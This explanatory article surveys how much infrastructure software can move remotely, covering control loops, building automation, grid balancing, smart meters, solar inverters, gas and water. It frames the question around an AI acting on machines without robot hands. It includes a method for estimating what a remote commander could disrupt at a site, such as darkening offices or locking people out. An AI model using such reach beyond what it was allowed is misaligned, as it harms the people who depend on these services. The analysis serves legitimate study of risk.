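# How much physical infrastructure is computer-actuated and remotely controllable

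## What it means for a computer to move a machine

Much of the machinery that daily life depends on moves when a computer sends it a signal. Software opens valves in waterworks, trips circuit breakers in substations and drives welding robots in car plants. Other machines, such as a garden tap or a hand-cranked winch, move only when a person moves them. Many software-controlled machines also stop eventually and need a person to load, unblock or repair them before they can run again.

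How far software reaches into the physical world has become a question about artificial intelligence because AI's abilities are so uneven. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) points out that nearly all of AI's visible progress has come in work that can be done inside a computer. If an AI system reasons well but has no skilled hands, how much could it do through machines that already take commands from software? People disagree about whether this would let it build things or mainly disrupt them, but both views depend on what the machines can actually do.

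This unevenness is called Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers but could not match the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Erdil (2024) notes in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that people struggle to multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads but can easily draw a box around every cat in a photograph, whereas computers could do the multiplication in the 1950s but could not box the cats until the 2010s.

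Moravec's paradox is not an established law. Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has ever tested it. Researchers pay little attention to the many tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the remaining tasks seem to show that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa. Computer vision was once a favourite example of the paradox, but its performance improved sharply around 2012. Narayanan calls relying on the paradox in the same way for robots "false comfort".

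It does describe robots in 2026 well, though. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten robot-control programs on 18 real tasks with two-armed robots, including hanging mugs, inserting a charger and capping a pen. The best program succeeded in 23 of 180 trials (12.8%), while people driving the same arms by remote control succeeded every time. In simulation, the best program had a success rate of 8.8%, compared with 76% for people. These people were expert operators, each with more than 1,500 hours of practice on real robots for the real tasks or more than 1,000 hours in simulation for the simulated ones, so an ordinary person would probably have done worse. Still, the comparison shows that the programs failed because of the software, since the arms were good enough for the tasks.

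Most industrial machinery is much easier for software to control than a pair of robotic arms. A pump, for example, has one shaft that turns faster or slower.

### One tank through a full cycle

Suppose a tank with a floor area of ten square metres supplies a village with water. The village draws five litres a second, and a pump can add up to twelve. A sensor, such as a float, radar or ultrasound gauge, measures the depth of the water. A small computer, called the controller, stores a target depth of 3.00 metres, known as the setpoint.

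The sensor reports 2.80 metres. The controller compares this with the setpoint, finds the water 0.20 metres short, and works out a command from a rule that an engineer wrote:

pump flow = 5 + 20 × (3.00 − depth), in litres per second

That gives nine litres a second. The command goes to the pump's motor, which speeds up. The motor is the actuator, the device that turns a signal into physical movement. Valve drives and circuit breakers are actuators too. Over the next minute the tank gains four litres a second more than it loses, 240 litres in all, and the water rises by 2.4 centimetres. The sensor measures the level again. The shortfall is now 17.6 centimetres, so the new command is about 8.5 litres a second. The pump slows as the shortfall shrinks. After twenty rounds the water is within two centimetres of the target.

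This is a closed control loop, because the result of each movement feeds back into the next command. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes it from an open loop, which follows fixed settings whatever happens (a timer that runs the pump from midnight to six, say), and from manual mode, in which people control everything. Loops repeat at intervals from milliseconds to minutes. A caretaker could run the village tank by hand, but some machinery has a controller because nobody could make corrections every few milliseconds.

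The simple rule above leaves a lasting error. If the village starts drawing eight litres a second, the water settles 15 centimetres too low, because the pump delivers eight litres a second only when the shortfall is that large. Engineers usually correct this by adding a term to the rule that grows for as long as the error persists. All of this is arithmetic repeated reliably, and it requires no intelligence in the ordinary sense.

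The controller at a site like this is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and drives actuators. If the tank stands on a remote hill, the operator may install a remote terminal unit (RTU), which sends data to a control centre and carries out commands from it, though a PLC can also fill this role. The control centre monitors and controls distant sites through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. In one layout that Stouffer and colleagues describe, the centre collects readings at set intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints as required.

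An operator follows all this on a screen, the human-machine interface, which shows water levels, pump status and alarms. The operator has only a few coarse commands. IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* lists start, stop, change setpoint and switch mode. The operator types 3.50 in place of 3.00, and the controller on the hill runs the motor from moment to moment to reach the new setpoint. Because the control loop runs locally at the tank, the controller can keep holding the last setpoint it received if the link to the control centre fails.

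Operational technology (OT) consists of sensors, controllers, actuators and the networks between them. It increasingly shares hardware and network standards with the office computing that handles email and invoices, but it is harder to interrupt. Restarting a frozen office computer is only a nuisance, whereas restarting the controller of a running process may be unacceptable, and operators often have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Stouffer and colleagues estimate that OT lasts 10 to 15 years or longer, compared with three to five years for office equipment. Some OT is also in places that are hard to reach.

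So far, language models have mostly been used on the office side. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners at home and in six other countries, uses the Purdue model, a common scheme that runs from level 0, the sensors and actuators, to levels 4 and 5, the business networks. It places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from lower levels, and simpler predictive models at the levels nearer the machines.

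### How far a command can travel

The Purdue levels describe a device's place in a hierarchy. Describing how far away a person or program can be and still move the machine requires a separate scale.

| Level of remote control | Where the command comes from | Everyday machine | The village tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person's hand only | Garden tap | A caretaker opens a valve |
| 1 | A computer that takes commands on site | Washing machine with no network connection | A PLC runs the pump, and a new setpoint means a visit |
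| 2 | Elsewhere, over a private network | Railway signal | A control centre sends setpoints over the water company's own radio |
| 3 | Elsewhere, through the public internet, a vendor's cloud or a mobile network | Door lock that opens from a phone | An engineer changes the setpoint through a vendor's app |

A machine's appearance rarely shows its level. For example, the server that decides whether an office door with a badge reader opens may be in the basement or, as Stouffer and colleagues note, in the cloud. The lock, bolt and motor can be identical in both cases, yet the door controlled from the basement may be at level 1, while the one controlled from the cloud is at level 3.

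Private networks are slightly harder to place on the scale, because some of them run as encrypted channels across the public internet. Those count as level 3 however good the encryption, because the scale measures reach, not how hard it would be for an outsider to misuse that reach.

Remote monitoring is also different from remote control. Some plants install a data diode, a device that lets readings out and blocks everything coming in. Remote engineers could then monitor the pumps but not operate them, so the pumps would stay at level 1.

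A machine's level can change over its life. Reuther's *Software-defined automation* describes factories moving their control logic from the dedicated PLC beside each machine to shared servers or the cloud, which could raise some equipment from level 1 to level 2 or 3. Reuther is an executive at an automation company, which is a reason to be skeptical of the paper's enthusiasm. Equipment stays in service for 10 to 15 years, so even a popular change would take a long time to spread.

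### Reachable is not the same as unattended

"Automated" can mean at least three things: a computer moves the machine, someone can command it remotely, or it runs without a human step. A machine can have one of these properties without the others. A human step is a physical act or approval without which the process stops.

The washing machine has the first property and lacks the other two. Its computer opens the water valve and spins the drum, but somebody has to load the clothes and take them out. The float valve in a toilet cistern refills the tank after every flush with no human step at all, and it contains no computer and accepts no commands. (It has no place on the scale above, for that reason.)

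In the *RoboDojo* tests, research groups can run their programs on robot arms through the cloud, so the arms sit at level 3. But before each trial, a person at the site puts the blocks, mugs and pens back where they started, matching the scene to a reference image on a screen. Without that person, a remote program could move the arm but would get only one attempt.

Stouffer and colleagues describe monitoring systems in which sensors have no direct connection to actuators. In one example, a sensor detects heat in a server room, and staff in a control centre switch on an extra air conditioner. The information is all electronic, but a person has to act on it before anything moves.

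Approvals and physical acts are both human steps, but removing them requires different changes. If a pump waits for an operator to click "confirm", a change to the software or the rules could remove the wait, though there may be excellent reasons to keep it. Stouffer and colleagues regard human oversight as essential in most safety-critical operations. If the pump waits for someone to clear weeds from its intake, someone has to go there or the owner has to buy a machine that clears weeds, regardless of the rules.

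Processes also differ in how long they can run before the next human step. The washing machine needs one every load, but the village tank may need none for months, so anyone watching it for a week would call it fully automatic. For this reason, claims that a system "runs itself" mean little without a length of time.

### What the installed hardware allows

A command can only select from the movements built into the machine. Suppose a fire breaks out in the village and demand rises to fifteen litres a second. The controller orders full speed, but the pump can deliver only twelve, and a tank that started with three metres of water is empty in under three hours. Better software might predict the shortage and fill the tank higher beforehand, if the walls are tall enough, but it could not make the pump deliver more than twelve litres a second.

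The installed equipment often limits the software's choices further. Software can change a pump's speed only if the pump has a variable-speed drive; otherwise, it can only start and stop the pump. It can bring in a standby pump only if one is already installed, with pipes and a powered valve to connect it. On hazardous processes, a safety instrumented system may override the command. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators that brings the process to a safe state when the process passes a limit.

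A pump of this kind has a seal where the turning shaft enters the casing, to keep water from escaping along the shaft. Seals wear out. With the right sensors, the controller can detect the leak and slow the pump, stop it or raise an alarm, but it cannot replace the seal, because the actuator can only turn the shaft. A mechanic has to cut the power, close the valves on either side (quite possibly by hand), open the casing, remove the old seal, fit the new one and bolt everything back together.

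That repair takes skilled hands, and robots are weak at such work. Newman counts about two dozen independent joint movements and some 17,000 touch sensors in a human hand, and finds that some robot hands match it on individual attributes but none matches the whole combination. Newman lists tightening a bolt in a cramped space among the tasks robots have yet to master. In *Evo-DexBench* (2026), a set of thirty tasks for robots with dexterous hands, the best program succeeded 24.4% of the time, and success rates were low on assembly, where parts have to line up precisely.

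Robots do better at simpler jobs. The system in *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026) learned from human demonstrations to pick up and place things like bottles and towels. It succeeded in 81.7% of attempts, but only 63.9% on manipulation and tool use. It seldom misidentified the task, and most of its remaining failures came from imprecise aim or too little force on contact. Fitting a pump seal requires both good aim and the right force, because the mechanic has to slide the seal squarely along the shaft and press it into place without damaging its face.

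## How to estimate what software can move at a site

The pump on the hill is one machine, whereas an office block or a factory may have hundreds. To estimate what someone could do at such a site from a distance:

1. List the actuators, down to every lock and relay. Note separately anything that moves by hand or without a signal.
2. Give each actuator a level of remote control from 0 to 3.
3. List the human steps, once for a normal day and once for a fault.
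4. Note the physical limits, such as motor size, stored fuel and interlocks (devices that block an action unless a condition is met).
5. State what a remote commander could bring about, what they could not, and for how long.

An existing OT inventory is a poor substitute for the list of actuators, because it may list thermometers alongside valves.

Finding an actuator's level means tracing its commands back to the furthest place they can come from, which the site's drawings may show incorrectly. Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected equipment, reports in *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) that CISA warned in July 2026 that operators, vendors and contractors sometimes install undocumented mobile modems. Such a modem can put a pump at level 3 when site staff believe it is at level 1.

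### A large office building

An example office building has twelve storeys, 30,000 square metres of floor space and 1,500 workers. Its building automation system, a network of sensors and controllers with a central computer, runs the ventilation, boilers and lighting. Traditional systems of this kind follow fixed schedules (Sun and Ahrens, *From automation to autonomous ecosystems*). In this building, a contractor changes the ventilation and boiler schedules through a web page, the owner switches the lights from another building over a private line, and a vendor's cloud service controls the door locks.

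The building is invented, and all the quantities and levels in the table are illustrative.

| System and number of moving devices | Level | Human steps | Physical limits | Remote commands could | Remote commands could not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilation: 250 fans, dampers and valves | 3 | None on a normal day; a technician replaces clogged filters and worn belts | Fan size | Change airflow and temperature floor by floor | Replace a filter |
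| Boilers: 9 burners, gas valves and pumps | 3 | None on a normal day; after a safety trip, someone presses a reset button on the boiler | Burner output; a separate cut-out stops the burner if the water overheats | Start or stop the heating, or change its setpoint | Override the cut-out or reset it |
| Door locks: 120 | 3 | People open and close the doors; a locksmith frees a jammed latch | The lock only holds or releases a latch; the inside handle works mechanically | Allow or refuse entry | Swing a door open or stop people leaving |
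| Lifts: 18 motors, brakes and door drives | 1 | Passengers press buttons; a technician frees a stuck lift | Rated load; interlocks stop the lift if a door is open | Nothing directly | Move a lift |
| Lighting: 250 relays | 2 | None on a normal day; an electrician replaces failed fittings | The relays only switch on and off | Darken or light a floor | Turn off battery-powered exit signs |
| Standby generator: 2 (starter and transfer switch) | 1 | Someone tests it monthly; a driver brings fuel in a long power cut | 5,000 litres of fuel, or 25 hours at 200 litres an hour | Nothing directly | Start it or refuel it |
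| Sprinklers: 3,000 heads | None | After a fire, a fitter replaces the opened heads | Each head opens only when heat breaks its glass bulb | Nothing | Release water |

A commander in another city could therefore darken the offices in seconds, let them grow cold overnight and keep people out. These effects would last until someone on site switched to manual fallback, running the equipment from local switches, or propped the doors open. The commander could also run the building well for weeks, since the ventilation, boilers and lights normally run unattended. Eventually a filter would clog or a boiler would trip, and someone would have to go to the plant room.

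Treating connected equipment as controllable is probably the easiest mistake in this kind of estimate. The lift company reads fault codes from its own office, the generator reports its fuel level, and a sensor in the sprinkler pipes signals the alarm panel when water is flowing. A survey of "connected equipment" would therefore include the lifts, generator and sprinklers, although none of them accepts a command from outside.

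The table leaves out an indirect way to start the generator. It starts automatically when mains power fails, so anyone who could cut the supply at a distant substation could start it without connecting to any system in the building. A careful estimate includes such dependencies at least one step beyond the site.

The answers might be different for the same equipment in another building. Some sprinkler systems, often in computer rooms, have an electrically operated valve that must open before water reaches the heads. Some lifts accept a few commands from the maintenance company.

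### Counts, capacity and control loops

A full survey of every site is impractical, so people use simpler measures. The simplest is the share of devices that software can move, but this depends on which devices are counted. In the office, 629 of the 649 actuators (97%) take commands from off site. The 3,000 sprinkler heads also move, and including them cuts the share to 17%. A count also gives the relay for one corridor's lights the same weight as the switch that transfers the building to its generator.

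Weighting by capacity, such as floor area, megawatts or litres a second, corrects for size and can change the answer a lot. In the US Energy Information Administration's 2018 survey of commercial buildings, automation systems controlled heating or cooling in 933,000 of 5.9 million buildings (16%) and lighting in 317,000 (5%), according to its *Table B13. Selected principal building activity* (2021). But the buildings with automated lighting are mostly large and account for 17% of floor space, according to the Lighting Controls Association's *DOE Profiles National Building Stock*. Buildings with occupancy sensors, which switch lights when people come and go, make up 17% of buildings but 46% of floor space.

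Shares of buildings are easily confused with shares of floor space. *Building Energy Management Control Systems for Small and Medium Commercial Buildings* (Nadel 2025) cites the same survey for its figure that 42% of buildings have control systems. It also gives shares by size: about 70% of buildings over 100,000 square feet, 26% of those between 10,000 and 50,000, and 11% of those under 10,000. Applying these to the EIA's counts gives roughly 16% overall, because seven in ten buildings are in the smallest group, so the 42% may be a share of floor space. The invented office is also far from typical, since only about 2% of US commercial buildings exceed 100,000 square feet.

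Capacity can understate or overstate how much software controls. A small valve on a cooling line can stop a very large machine, yet it accounts for almost none of the site's capacity. A building counts in full whether its automation system adjusts every damper or only turns the fans on at a set time.

In process plants, engineers often look at control loops, like the one that held the water level in the village tank. *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) says a single refinery engineer is responsible for 400 to 500 loops. Loops drift out of adjustment, and even a good controller performs badly if its valve malfunctions. *The Future Internet of Things and Security of its Control Systems* (2016) cites a 2015 estimate that in a typical plant 30% of loops run in manual mode, 15% have an output out of range, 30% make the process more variable, and only 25% improve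 it.

Those figures are old and easy to misread. When a loop is in manual mode, the automatic rule is off, but an operator often sets the valve's position from a screen in the control room. The valve then still moves on a computer's signal, which in some plants could come from much further away. So the 30% measures how often people have taken over the decisions, and the share of valves that software could move may be much higher.

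### Scans of the public internet

The figures that get the most attention come from internet scans. A scanner sends messages to internet addresses in the protocols that industrial devices use to exchange readings and commands, and records which addresses reply. Censys found an average of about 134,000 responding machines in early 2026, up from 129,000 in 2024. More than 40,000 of them were in the United States.

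Other scanners get different totals. The security company Bitsight counts the distinct addresses it sees in a month. *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (Umbelino, 2026) reports about 180,000 a month for 2025 using 15 protocols, or about 170,000 using the 13 Bitsight tracked before. Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, showed just over 100,000 in mid-2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Up to 25% of Internet-Exposed ICS Are Honeypots*. The nonprofit Shadowserver looks for 19 protocols, according to its *Accessible ICS Report*, and sends its results to network owners so they can block access.

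The number of industrial control systems a scan finds depends heavily on how replies are checked. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) counted a host only if it completed a full exchange in an industrial protocol. Counting every host with the right network port open produced about 23 times as many, and the extra hosts were not industrial control systems.

Many of the hosts that do reply properly are decoys, called honeypots, which researchers and security companies run to observe intruders. Mladenov and colleagues looked for known decoy software, hosts in commercial data centres (where factory controllers are unlikely to be), and hosts offering unusually many services. They classed about 15% of roughly 140,000 hosts as suspected decoys in April 2024, and 25% of roughly 150,000 in January 2025. The method caught both decoys they had set up as a test, but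 a third of the suspected decoys were low-confidence cases.

If a quarter of Censys' 134,000 hosts were decoys, about 100,000 would remain, close to the total from Shodan, which filters out decoys. The match may be a coincidence, because the scans differ in date and method, and a Censys researcher told SecurityWeek that the company typically sees a smaller proportion of decoys.

Counts of exposed hosts can also overstate the number of sites, because one site may have several hosts. After attacks on US water systems in July 2026, *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (Cheek, 2026) compared US counts of exposed controllers from one manufacturer, Rockwell Automation: 3,891 hosts from Censys in April, 2,945 from Censys at the end of July, and 1,610 from Cheek's own company, Flare. In a sample of 434 hosts, many had neighbouring addresses and probably belonged to the same site. Grouping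 those hosts together left 285 groups. At that ratio, the 2,945 hosts would be about 1,900 installations, though this correction is rough because the sample was not random.

Cheek also found that about a third of the Rockwell hosts in Censys' worldwide count were mobile modems with a controller behind them. Many connections were intermittent. A snapshot contained 1,512 hosts after Cheek removed decoys, while a month of collection yielded 2,810. The snapshot is a reasonable estimate of how many controllers are reachable at a given moment, and the monthly count is a reasonable estimate of how many are reachable at some point in a month.

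Building controls have had similar problems for years. Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2019), in *Industrial Control Systems*, started with 48,803 replies from December 2018 in BACnet, a common building-automation protocol. Removing bad data, repeat sightings and decoys left about 13,200 plausible devices.

A reply does not show that a device can be controlled remotely, either. One of the protocols in Bitsight's count is used by a program that reports the state of backup batteries, and Umbelino notes that the program is exposed, not the battery unit itself. Some exposed equipment is easy to control, though. Censys' *Internet-Connected Industrial Control Systems (Part One)* (2024) found that nearly half of the exposed control screens for water systems allowed changes without a login. Even then, a scan usually doesn't show whether the equipment runs a city's main pump or a fountain.

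Scans also miss many devices, including level 2 equipment on closed private networks and devices that a mobile carrier keeps behind shared addresses. A thermostat that contacts its vendor's cloud and accepts no incoming connections is at level 3 but may never appear in a scan. The invented office could have hundreds of remotely controllable actuators without adding to Censys' total.

Devices exposed to the internet are a poor sample of industrial equipment in general. About 70% of the hosts in Censys' 2026 count were on consumer and mobile networks, which often serve places like pump houses and remote wells. In Censys' 2024 study, more than half of about 40,000 exposed US devices were building controls. A large refinery with good network security might have thousands of actuators and no exposed hosts, so conclusions about pump houses could easily be wrong for refineries.

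### Choosing a denominator

Nobody knows how many devices exist, so none of these totals can be converted into a percentage of the world's infrastructure. Many owners lack a full count of their own devices. According to SecurityWeek, only 21% of industrial security leaders report having a complete inventory of their OT equipment.

Umbelino works around the gap by dividing each country's exposed addresses by its industrial energy use. Portugal had about 1,100 addresses and the United Kingdom about 2,600, but Portugal had more per unit of energy. This is a sensible way to compare countries, though it makes a country with many small workshops look more exposed than one with a few steelworks. It also doesn't measure what fraction of either country's machines software can move.

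Even with a complete world inventory, someone would have to decide whether a sprinkler head counts, whether a crane counts the same as a light relay, whether level 1 is enough, and how long a machine has to run unattended. Reasonable choices could produce almost any answer, as they did for the one office building.

Narrower denominators are easier to defend because someone can list the whole population, or sample it properly, and the unit suits a particular question. Examples include the commercial buildings in a national survey, the floor space of those buildings, the generating capacity on one grid, the control loops in one refinery, and one manufacturer's controllers in one country. Floor space is good for estimating how much heating a command could switch off, while the number of buildings is better for estimating how many owners would have to fix something.

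The question still has to specify the level of remote control. The EIA's 16% combines automation systems at levels 1, 2 and 3. The closest measure of level 3 in its survey is the number of buildings with internet-connected or smart thermostats, which was 325,000 in 2018, or about 5%. Some of those buildings may also have an automation system, so adding the two percentages would count them twice.

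## Electricity, gas and water networks

Electricity, gas and water companies controlled equipment remotely long before offices had computer networks, because their switches, valves and pumps are far apart and many sites have no staff. Most of this control runs over private links, which puts it at level 2, whereas rooftop solar has developed largely at level 3.

### Keeping supply and demand equal

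Power plants have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. An imbalance changes the grid's frequency, the number of cycles the alternating current completes each second, which should be 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a guide from the body that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, compares frequency to the water level in a tank. Frequency falls when customers draw more than the plants supply and rises when they draw less.

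Each generator's governor makes the fastest corrections. It senses the local frequency and adjusts the plant's output without any outside signal, much as cruise control adjusts a car's engine. At a typical setting, a frequency error of 3 hertz would change the plant's output by its full capacity. A drop of 0.3 hertz, a serious disturbance, would therefore make a 500-megawatt plant add about 50 megawatts, if it had that much to spare. Governors stop the fall but do not bring the frequency back to 60 hertz, for the same reason that the simple rule in the village left the water below its target.

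Automatic generation control (AGC) does bring it back. This is software in a control centre that adjusts power plants every few seconds. It calculates how far its own area of the grid is out of balance, a quantity called the area control error (ACE). Leaving out small corrections for meter and clock errors, the formula is:

ACE = (actual outflow − scheduled outflow) − 10 × B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

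Outflow is the power going to neighbouring areas, in megawatts. B is the area's required share of frequency support, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz.

In an example from NERC, an area has agreed to buy 300 megawatts but is taking 310, so the first part of the formula is −10. Its B is −50 and the frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz, so the second part adds 5. The ACE is −5 megawatts, so the area should generate 5 megawatts more. Without the frequency term, it would have added 10, raising the already high frequency further.

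PJM, the largest US grid operator, covers all or part of 13 states. Its *Manual 12, Balancing Operations* (2026) says that its automatic generation control (AGC) program runs every two seconds. PJM sends the resulting signal to the companies that own the power plants, and their systems divide it among individual generators. This is too fast for a person to approve each signal, but AGC can only move plants within the range their owners have committed. Operators can adjust generation manually if AGC fails, as NERC's *Standard BAL-005-0* (2005), since replaced, required them to do.

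Larger adjustments require a human decision. Every five minutes, PJM's software calculates the cheapest ways to meet demand without overloading the lines. A dispatcher picks one of the solutions, sometimes after correcting for a bad forecast, and each plant receives a target in megawatts. Each plant's owner remains responsible for physically controlling it. At some plants the target can go straight into the control system, while at others an operator reads it and makes the change. PJM and the plants keep direct phone lines and satellite links as backups.

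Britain's control room has gone further in sending instructions electronically, with a tool that lets engineers send hundreds of instructions to batteries and small power plants at the press of a button (Industrial News, *National Grid ESO launches Open Balancing Platform*). The engineers still choose, but sending hundreds of instructions with one press is a much weaker check than deciding on each one separately. Battery owners complain about the engineers' choices. The "skip rate" measures how often the control room uses a costlier option when a cheaper one could have done the job. For batteries it averaged 38% in the first half of 2026, down from 49% a year earlier, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). Some skips are unavoidable, because a line may be full or a battery unavailable.

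### Breakers and substations

A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the heavy current of a power line. Many breakers are in substations, where lines meet and transformers change the voltage. In a large substation, a control-room operator can usually open or close a breaker from a screen. A command to open travels over a private network to a remote terminal unit (RTU), which energises a coil. The coil releases a spring that separates the contacts in a fraction of a second. The operator typically selects the breaker and then confirms, so planned switching includes an approval.

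Breakers also open without approval when a protective relay detects a fault. On many overhead lines, an automatic recloser cuts the current and restores it after a short pause, because a branch that brushes a wire often falls clear. If the fault is still there, the recloser opens again, and after a few attempts it stays open until someone intervenes. The recloser can do this without a link to a control centre. Some distribution companies also run software that locates the faulty section and reroutes power around it, with or without an operator's approval.

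Remote switching becomes less common closer to the customer, and a simple count of substations hides how much that matters. E-Distribuzione (2026), Italy's largest distribution company, had 1,781 primary substations at the end of 2025, which take power from high-voltage lines. It also had 447,980 secondary substations, which lower the voltage for streets and villages. With 31 million low-voltage customers, that is an average of about 17,400 per primary substation and 69 per secondary one. If the company could switch only the primary substations remotely, it would control 0.4% of its substations and could still black out nearly all its customers. (The real share is higher, because it has fitted remote control to many secondary substations too.)

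Other companies have less remote control. Enlit World's *The future role of DSOs* reports on an older survey of European distribution companies. Almost all had a SCADA system, but more than three-quarters could remotely control fewer than one in ten of their medium-voltage substations. Smart-meter rollout averaged only 38.5% in the survey, so remote switching has probably also spread since then. Many of Europe's distribution companies are small. pv magazine (2026) reports that 92% serve fewer than 100,000 customers, citing ACER, the EU energy regulators' agency. Better figures may come, since national regulators are expected under EU law to monitor real-time control of substations, according to the EU DSO Entity, the distribution companies' official body.

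Where substations have no remote control, a technician responding to a fault has to drive from one to the next, opening and closing switches by hand until the damaged cable is isolated and everyone else has power again.

### Smart meters

Smart meters send their readings to the utility, and many also contain a switch that can cut off the customer. The EIA counted about 119 million smart electricity meters in 2022, or 72% of all US electricity meters. Fewer can disconnect a customer. Household meters often have the switch, but meters at large commercial sites usually don't, because the full current never passes through them.

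In Italy the two numbers are much closer. E-Distribuzione began installing meters with a remotely operated breaker in the early 2000s, and most of its 31 million low-voltage customers now have one. A meter can only connect or disconnect a home, but Italy has one of the world's largest sets of remotely controllable switches for this purpose.

### Solar inverters and their makers' clouds

Solar panels produce direct current, which an inverter converts to alternating current for the grid. Software can raise or lower an inverter's output within what the sunlight allows, or open a relay to disconnect it. The consultancy DNV (2025), in a study for the trade association SolarPower Europe, examined who can send these commands in Europe and found that this differs above and below a capacity of about one megawatt.

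Larger solar plants generally have restricted remote access. The grid operator can control them, and the inverter maker usually loses direct access once the plant is running. Smaller plants, on houses, shops and warehouses, typically connect to the inverter maker's cloud through the building's internet service or a mobile network. The maker, the installer and any company that pools many small plants to sell their output can send them commands. The grid operator is responsible for balancing the grid but usually has no direct access to these smaller plants, so it may have less control over them than a manufacturer on another continent.

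DNV assumes 70% of small European solar installations are online but estimates the real share is above 90%, partly because some makers limit the warranty on unconnected inverters. Home batteries often have the same kind of cloud connection, and the companies that pool solar plants also pool batteries.

The European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC) says two Chinese inverter makers, Huawei and Sungrow, have remote access to 168 gigawatts of solar capacity in Europe, which would be about half of the 338 gigawatts installed at the end of 2024. PV Tech's *ESMC calls for restriction of remote access to PV inverters from China* quotes the council's broader figure of more than 200 gigawatts connected through Chinese-made inverters. The council represents European makers, who compete with these companies. If the 168 gigawatts includes large plants, as seems likely, DNV's findings suggest that Huawei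 and Sungrow cannot directly command all of it.

According to Digital Forensics Magazine, the security company Bitdefender estimated that the platforms of two other Chinese companies, Solarman and Deye, coordinate about 195 gigawatts of solar capacity worldwide. Capacity is what the panels produce in full sun, so at night there is no output for a command to switch off.

Losing a small part of these totals would be enough to cause trouble on a sunny day. DNV concluded that compromising 3 gigawatts could significantly affect Europe's grid. That is also about the largest sudden loss the continental European grid keeps reserves to cover. Inverters have to disconnect if the frequency leaves the range from 47.5 to 51.5 hertz, so a large enough loss could cause more of them to disconnect.

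In the one well-known case of inverters stopping against their owners' wishes, some inverters in the United States shut down in November 2024 and displayed a message telling the owner to contact the dealer. The Chinese maker, Deye, told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that only "a few inverters" had shown the message, all of them in the US, and that it had not controlled any of them remotely. Deye said the devices regularly check whether they are authorised for use in their location, and that the message appeared automatically when this check failed. It also said its distributors' contracts forbid the sale of uncertified products in the US.

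BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan* describes a wider shutdown and reports that inverters without an internet connection would continue to work. If that is right, the shutdown depended on the connection, even if it was triggered by a rule written into the software in advance rather than a live command. The message named Sol-Ark, a US company that sells its own inverters with Deye hardware. Sol-Ark said the affected inverters were unauthorised Deye-branded imports that it had no control over, and offered their owners replacements at a reduced price. The number of inverters that stopped remains unclear.

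Reuters reported in May 2025, in an article republished by TechCentral, that US experts who take equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese inverters. They had reportedly also found such devices, including cellular radios, in batteries from several Chinese suppliers. Like the undocumented modems that CISA warned about, a radio of this kind could bypass a utility's firewall and put a plant at level 3 without its owner knowing.

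The evidence for this is thin. Reuters relied on two unnamed people, who did not identify the makers or say how many devices the experts had found. pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) adds that the magazine could not verify the story. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused critics of "distorting and smearing China's infrastructure achievements". The US Department of Energy said such functions might not be malicious, but buyers needed to know about them. An undocumented radio could be there because the maker uses the same circuit board in other products. Finding one would show that a channel might exist, but not that anyone planned to use it.

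Governments have responded mainly by restricting new equipment. Lithuania passed a law in November 2024 limiting Chinese makers' remote access to solar and wind plants, according to PV Tech. In July 2026 the US communications regulator, the FCC, stopped approving new models of foreign-made inverters, which need its approval to be sold. A month later it narrowed the restriction to grid-connected inverters capable of remote communication, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The European Commission is restricting EU funding for projects with Chinese-made inverters, and *Impacts of the EU inverter ban* (2026) discusses whether European suppliers are ready.

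The US rule leaves the inverters already on roofs in place. It would also have restricted updates to their software, but the FCC waived that restriction the same day, as Stoel Rives' *It Happened* (2026) explains. There is a good reason for the waiver, since updates fix security flaws, but it also leaves makers a way to change how the inverters behave.

### Gas pipelines

Gas companies push gas through long-distance pipelines using compressor stations, typically spaced 80 to 160 kilometres apart. Control-room staff can start and stop many of the compressors, change their pressure setpoints and operate some of the valves, usually over private communication links. This work is less urgent than balancing electricity because the pipeline itself stores gas, so a compressor can often stop for some time before customers notice.

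Workers must still operate many valves on older pipelines by hand. When a gas pipeline ruptured in San Bruno, California, in 2010, the operator took 95 minutes to stop the flow because mechanics had to drive to the valves and close them. A 2022 US rule requires remotely controlled or automatic shut-off valves on most new and fully replaced pipelines at least six inches (15 centimetres) in diameter, but it does not require operators to add them to other existing pipelines.

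Local gas networks have less equipment that can be operated remotely. Purely mechanical, spring-loaded regulators provide much of the pressure control. A large gas company may adjust pressure at its main stations from a control room, while a small municipal one may read pressure remotely but have staff turn the valves with a key.

Gas is also slow to restore. If pressure in a neighbourhood drops too low, flames go out, and gas could escape from unlit appliances when the pressure returns. So technicians have to shut off the gas to each home, refill the pipes, and return to relight the appliances. This took about a week after about 7,500 customers on Aquidneck Island in Rhode Island lost their gas in January 2019. Suppliers can close the valve in a British smart gas meter remotely, but as a similar precaution, someone at the home has to reopen it.

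### Waterworks

A large water company may run dozens of unstaffed pumping stations from one control room. Operators, or software following a schedule, start pumps at night when electricity is cheap, open valves to move water between districts, and change setpoints at the treatment works. A local controller usually handles chemical dosing. It measures the flow of water and the chlorine left in it, and adjusts the speed of a small dosing pump.

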